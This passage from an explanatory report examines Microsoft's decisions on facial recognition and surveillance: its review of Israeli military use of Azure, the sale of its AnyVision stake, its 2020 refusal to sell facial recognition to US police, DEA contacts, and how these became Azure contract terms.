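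On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the system reportedly captured millions of calls a day. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to the unit. Microsoft hired Covington again, and on 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's services.

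The contract helped because its terms prohibited mass surveillance and bound the ministry itself. Microsoft also had its own records of how much storage the ministry was using and where. Seven weeks after the article appeared, it could act on incomplete evidence by withdrawing particular services while keeping the rest of the relationship. With AnyVision, it could only keep or sell its shares.

But Microsoft's records did not show what the ministry had stored. Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the customer's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They relied on financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The investigation was in one respect narrower than the AnyVision audit, for which Covington had interviewed third parties. In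 both cases Microsoft learned of the alleged surveillance from journalists.

Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, better guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It also promised to look again at how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances.

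The last measure suggests Microsoft was worried about secrecy inside its own company. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli unit was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. If the unit did withhold information, even full ownership had not given Microsoft the oversight it found lacking in a minority stake.

Switching off the services had some of the same weakness as selling the shares, because Microsoft could stop the military from keeping the recordings on Azure but could not make it delete them. Microsoft itself noted reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step. Human Rights Watch and other rights groups also asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities.

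## How is the sale related to Microsoft's refusal to sell facial recognition to US police?

Microsoft announced the sale and the refusal eleven weeks apart, and both draw on its six principles, but there is no good evidence that the sale led to the refusal. Microsoft explained the sale in March 2020 by saying that a small shareholder has too little control, and the refusal in June by saying that no national law governed police use of the technology. Neither policy would have stopped AnyVision from selling to an army or a police force.

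### The June announcement

On 11 June 2020, Brad Smith told the Washington Post in a live interview that Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". In the transcript printed in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020), Smith credits the lack of police sales to "the principles that we put in place". If he was right about current sales, the announcement did not end any, but it turned a practice Microsoft could have dropped quietly into a public promise. It is less clear whether Microsoft had police customers in the past, because it refused, as did Amazon and IBM, to tell BuzzFeed News which departments, if any, had used its services.

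Protests against police violence had spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May. On Monday of that week, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On Wednesday, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then pressed Microsoft to take a position, and Smith announced its refusal on Thursday. Unlike Amazon's pause, which would expire whether or not Congress acted, Microsoft's refusal had no end date.

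Smith also promised extra review of other uses of the technology. Microsoft already had an internal committee that considered sales to particular customers but would not publish the committee's criteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

### Did the sale lead to the refusal?

Microsoft does not appear to have ever said that the two decisions were related. Smith does not mention AnyVision in Bekker's transcript. Microsoft's *Human Rights Day 2020* (2020), a post on the company's human rights work that year, discusses racial discrimination in US policing but neither decision. This silence is only weak evidence that the decisions were unrelated, since Smith was talking about American police and had little reason to bring up an embarrassing investment. But the protests explain the timing of the refusal well enough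 without AnyVision. IBM and Amazon, which had not just been through an audit of an Israeli start-up, announced similar restrictions in the same week.

Microsoft had also turned down some police work before it invested in AnyVision. In April 2019 Smith said Microsoft had rejected a California law enforcement agency's request for facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019). Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) quotes him as saying the officers wanted to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over". Microsoft expected the software to make more mistakes with women and minorities because it had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. It expected those mistakes to lead police to hold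 more innocent people from those groups for questioning.

Microsoft's refusal of the California deal applied to only one customer. The company had sold the technology to an American prison, and in December 2018 it had stopped short of ruling out police sales, according to the Reuters report in Zee Business, *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. Better training data might have resolved the objection to the California deal, but it would not have met Smith's 2020 condition, which was a law.

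M12 invested in AnyVision two months after Smith told that story. Microsoft was evidently more careful about what it sold than about what it funded, and the March 2020 policy narrowed that difference. The sale and the police refusal can therefore both be read as later, stricter applications of the 2018 principles. On that reading, they are related, but neither caused the other.

The reasons for the two decisions are harder to reconcile. In March Microsoft said it preferred commercial relationships to minority investments because they gave it more control over how customers used sensitive technology. In June it refused to sell facial recognition to US police, although it could have written conditions into every contract. Smith apparently thought a supplier's terms were no substitute for a law. He had a good case, because a law can bind every vendor and give people rights against the police,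 while a contract between Microsoft and a police department does neither. But this limits the argument for selling the AnyVision stake, since a supplier may well have more control than a minority shareholder and still not have enough.

### The two policies and a company like AnyVision

The March column of this table follows the joint statement published by M12, and the June column follows Smith's remarks.

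| | End of minority investments | Police refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 March 2020 | 11 June 2020 |
| What Microsoft ruled out | Minority stakes in companies that sell facial recognition | Sales of its own facial recognition |
| Who is affected | Companies looking for investment | Police departments |
| Where it applies | Worldwide | United States |
| Reason given | A minority stake gives too little oversight | No national law governs the technology |
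| Condition for ending it | None announced | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

Neither of Microsoft's policies would stop a company like AnyVision from selling its own facial recognition software to a foreign army or an American police force. Under the March policy, Microsoft would not buy a minority stake in the company, but the company could find other investors, as AnyVision did. The June policy would not affect either sale because the software isn't Microsoft's. The only arrangement Microsoft made that applied to AnyVision's own customers was AnyVision's promise to follow Microsoft's principles, which Microsoft gave up in March.

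If the company built its product on Microsoft's facial-recognition service, however, it could not sell that product to US police, because Microsoft's terms ban use of the service "by or for" them. The ban would not cover a foreign army, though other terms might prohibit the army's intended use.

In an intermediate case, the company runs its own algorithm on computers rented from Azure. The police ban covers Microsoft's facial-recognition features but doesn't clearly extend to another company's software on a rented machine. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to study the effects of its sales to US law enforcement, including this kind of relationship. In *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, Gare Smith, Hart and colleagues (2023) concluded that Microsoft was usually an "upstream provider of platforms" and that this weakened its responsibility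 for what police did with other developers' applications. They counted the police ban among Microsoft's safeguards, but recommended that it try to reduce harm even where it provides only the platform. They thought Microsoft had a clearer responsibility where its consultants had helped develop a system, as those consultants had for the New York police.

### Late, and on whose terms?

The ACLU grudgingly welcomed the refusal. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, called the companies' action "as little and as late as it may be". In January 2019 the ACLU had led more than 80 civil rights groups in asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. It complained that Microsoft had instead backed bills in several states that would "legitimize and expand" police use. The ACLU and its allies had helped defeat one of these bills in California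 earlier in June 2020. The EFF called the refusal a good step but wanted it to be permanent.

The charge of lateness is fair, although Microsoft could answer that it had already been refusing some police sales. The dispute over legislation is harder to settle. Smith wanted legislators to set rules for police use. He argued that company refusals could not solve the problem, because if "all of the responsible companies in the country cede this market", police would buy from less scrupulous ones. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reports both this argument and Cagle's reply that Congress and the states should stop police use altogether.

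Smith's model was a law that Washington, Microsoft's home state, had passed in March 2020. It required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition in an investigation, except in an emergency, and required vendors to let others test their products. Such a law would restrict police in places that had no rules on facial recognition. But San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had already banned government use of the technology, and campaigners for more bans had reason to fear that a state law permitting it would make those bans harder to win.

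Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the kind of law it was lobbying for, which would meet its own condition for ending its refusal to sell to police. This explains why the ACLU distrusted a refusal that depended on such a law, though it doesn't make the law bad. Smith did not say who would decide whether a law was "grounded in human rights", but in practice Microsoft would decide.

Smith's point about ceding the market also applies to the AnyVision sale, since other investors kept funding the company after Microsoft withdrew. In June, Smith at least combined the refusal to sell to police with a demand for a law that would bind companies that stayed in the market. The published text of the March announcement contains no such demand.

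### Federal agencies

Smith had spoken only of "police departments", a term that does not ordinarily include the FBI, the immigration authorities or other federal agencies. When asked directly about federal agencies a week later, he said that no federal law enforcement agency was using Microsoft's facial recognition, but would not commit to a moratorium, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. He promised only that Microsoft would not allow uses that put "people's fundamental rights at risk". He also pointed out that the federal government does much more than law enforcement, but Microsoft could have refused law-enforcement uses without restricting others.

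The day before, the ACLU had released emails about Microsoft's dealings with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the ACLU accused the company of marketing facial recognition "aggressively" to the DEA in 2017 and 2018.

The emails, which ACLU of Massachusetts (2020) published in redacted form, confirm that Microsoft offered facial recognition to the DEA and show that the agency was interested from the start. In September 2017 the DEA's chief technology officer was already planning a pilot project and arranging for Microsoft's specialists to visit. On 1 November Microsoft demonstrated facial recognition, translation and other services to DEA staff at its office in Reston, Virginia. Afterwards a Microsoft employee listed what the face service could do, including "develop a face database", and asked about "the next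 step on a prototype".

The outcome is uncertain. In November 2018 someone wrote to a DEA employee about a recent "proof of concept" that had included facial recognition. BuzzFeed News treats what seems to be the same email as another pitch from Microsoft, but the writer mentions working with Microsoft's AI team and extending "our cloud environment", which sounds more like someone on the DEA's side. A week later, DEA staff were told in another email that they could now run Microsoft's face matching on their own premises, where Microsoft would have seen less of what they did.

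The ACLU concluded that the DEA had tried the technology but apparently hadn't bought it by November 2018, partly because of criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition. DEA lawyers discussed that criticism in December 2018, and one wrote that the agency did not use the technology. But the DEA blacked out much of the emails, and the readable parts don't clearly connect the criticism with a decision not to buy. These contacts show that Microsoft had seen federal law enforcement as a possible market, which makes Smith's choice of words in June 2020 look less like an oversight. Nearly all of them took place before Microsoft published its principles, so they aren't evidence that it broke them.

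In 2021 Microsoft opposed a wider ban, proposed by its shareholder Harrington Investments, on selling facial recognition to any government body. Microsoft objected to a "blunt prohibition" that would also prevent beneficial uses, according to Tech Brew's *Pushback against facial recognition tech is spilling into shareholder meetings* (2021). Microsoft (2021) reported that shareholders voted the proposal down.

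### From a promise to contract terms

Microsoft wrote the refusal into the terms for Azure. The access rules for its video-analysis service prohibit the use of Microsoft's facial-recognition services "by or for a police department in the United States". The word "for" means the ban also covers a contractor who runs searches on behalf of the police.

From June 2022 Microsoft also screened new customers through Limited Access, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get their intended use approved or lose the service. This let Microsoft turn away unsuitable customers in advance, instead of relying only on customers to obey a ban in its terms or on somebody noticing a breach.

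In May 2024 Microsoft put the police ban into the code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* accurately describes this as a clarification, since the earlier terms had already prohibited any user from identifying people by their faces, though some reports presented it as a new restriction. The code also barred police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people "in the wild", much like the use Smith had refused to supply in California. Hale, in *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*, noted that the wording seemed not to cover fixed cameras outside the United States.

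Some of Microsoft's later terms made the omission of federal agencies explicit. In September 2024 its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* still referred to "a police department in the United States". The code that replaced it in 2025, which covers all of Microsoft's AI services, bans facial recognition for "a state or local police department". Microsoft did not list this as a change of policy, and may only have been spelling out what it had always meant. The ban does not cover the DEA or the FBI, though the code's other rules still apply to them.

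Microsoft's other rules now cover much of what AnyVision sold. The 2025 code prohibits customers from tracking people or identifying them in real time without their valid consent. A watchlist product like Better Tomorrow would break that rule if it were built on Microsoft's services, whether the buyer was an army or a shop.

Checkpoint gates are a harder case. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Face service lists one-to-one checks for access to physical spaces among the uses governments may apply for. It also advises customers not to use the service where people have no real choice about enrolling. Palestinian workers had no real choice at the Qalandia checkpoint, because they could not pass without a biometric card. An army could therefore apply for a listed use in a setting that Microsoft advises against, and Microsoft would have to decide whether to allow it.

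The same documentation still contains the police ban, which anyone who sets up the Face service must agree to. Microsoft says there that the ban will last until "strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted". So six years after Smith's interview, Microsoft did not regard its condition as met. This wording is also looser than Smith's, because it no longer requires the regulation to be national.
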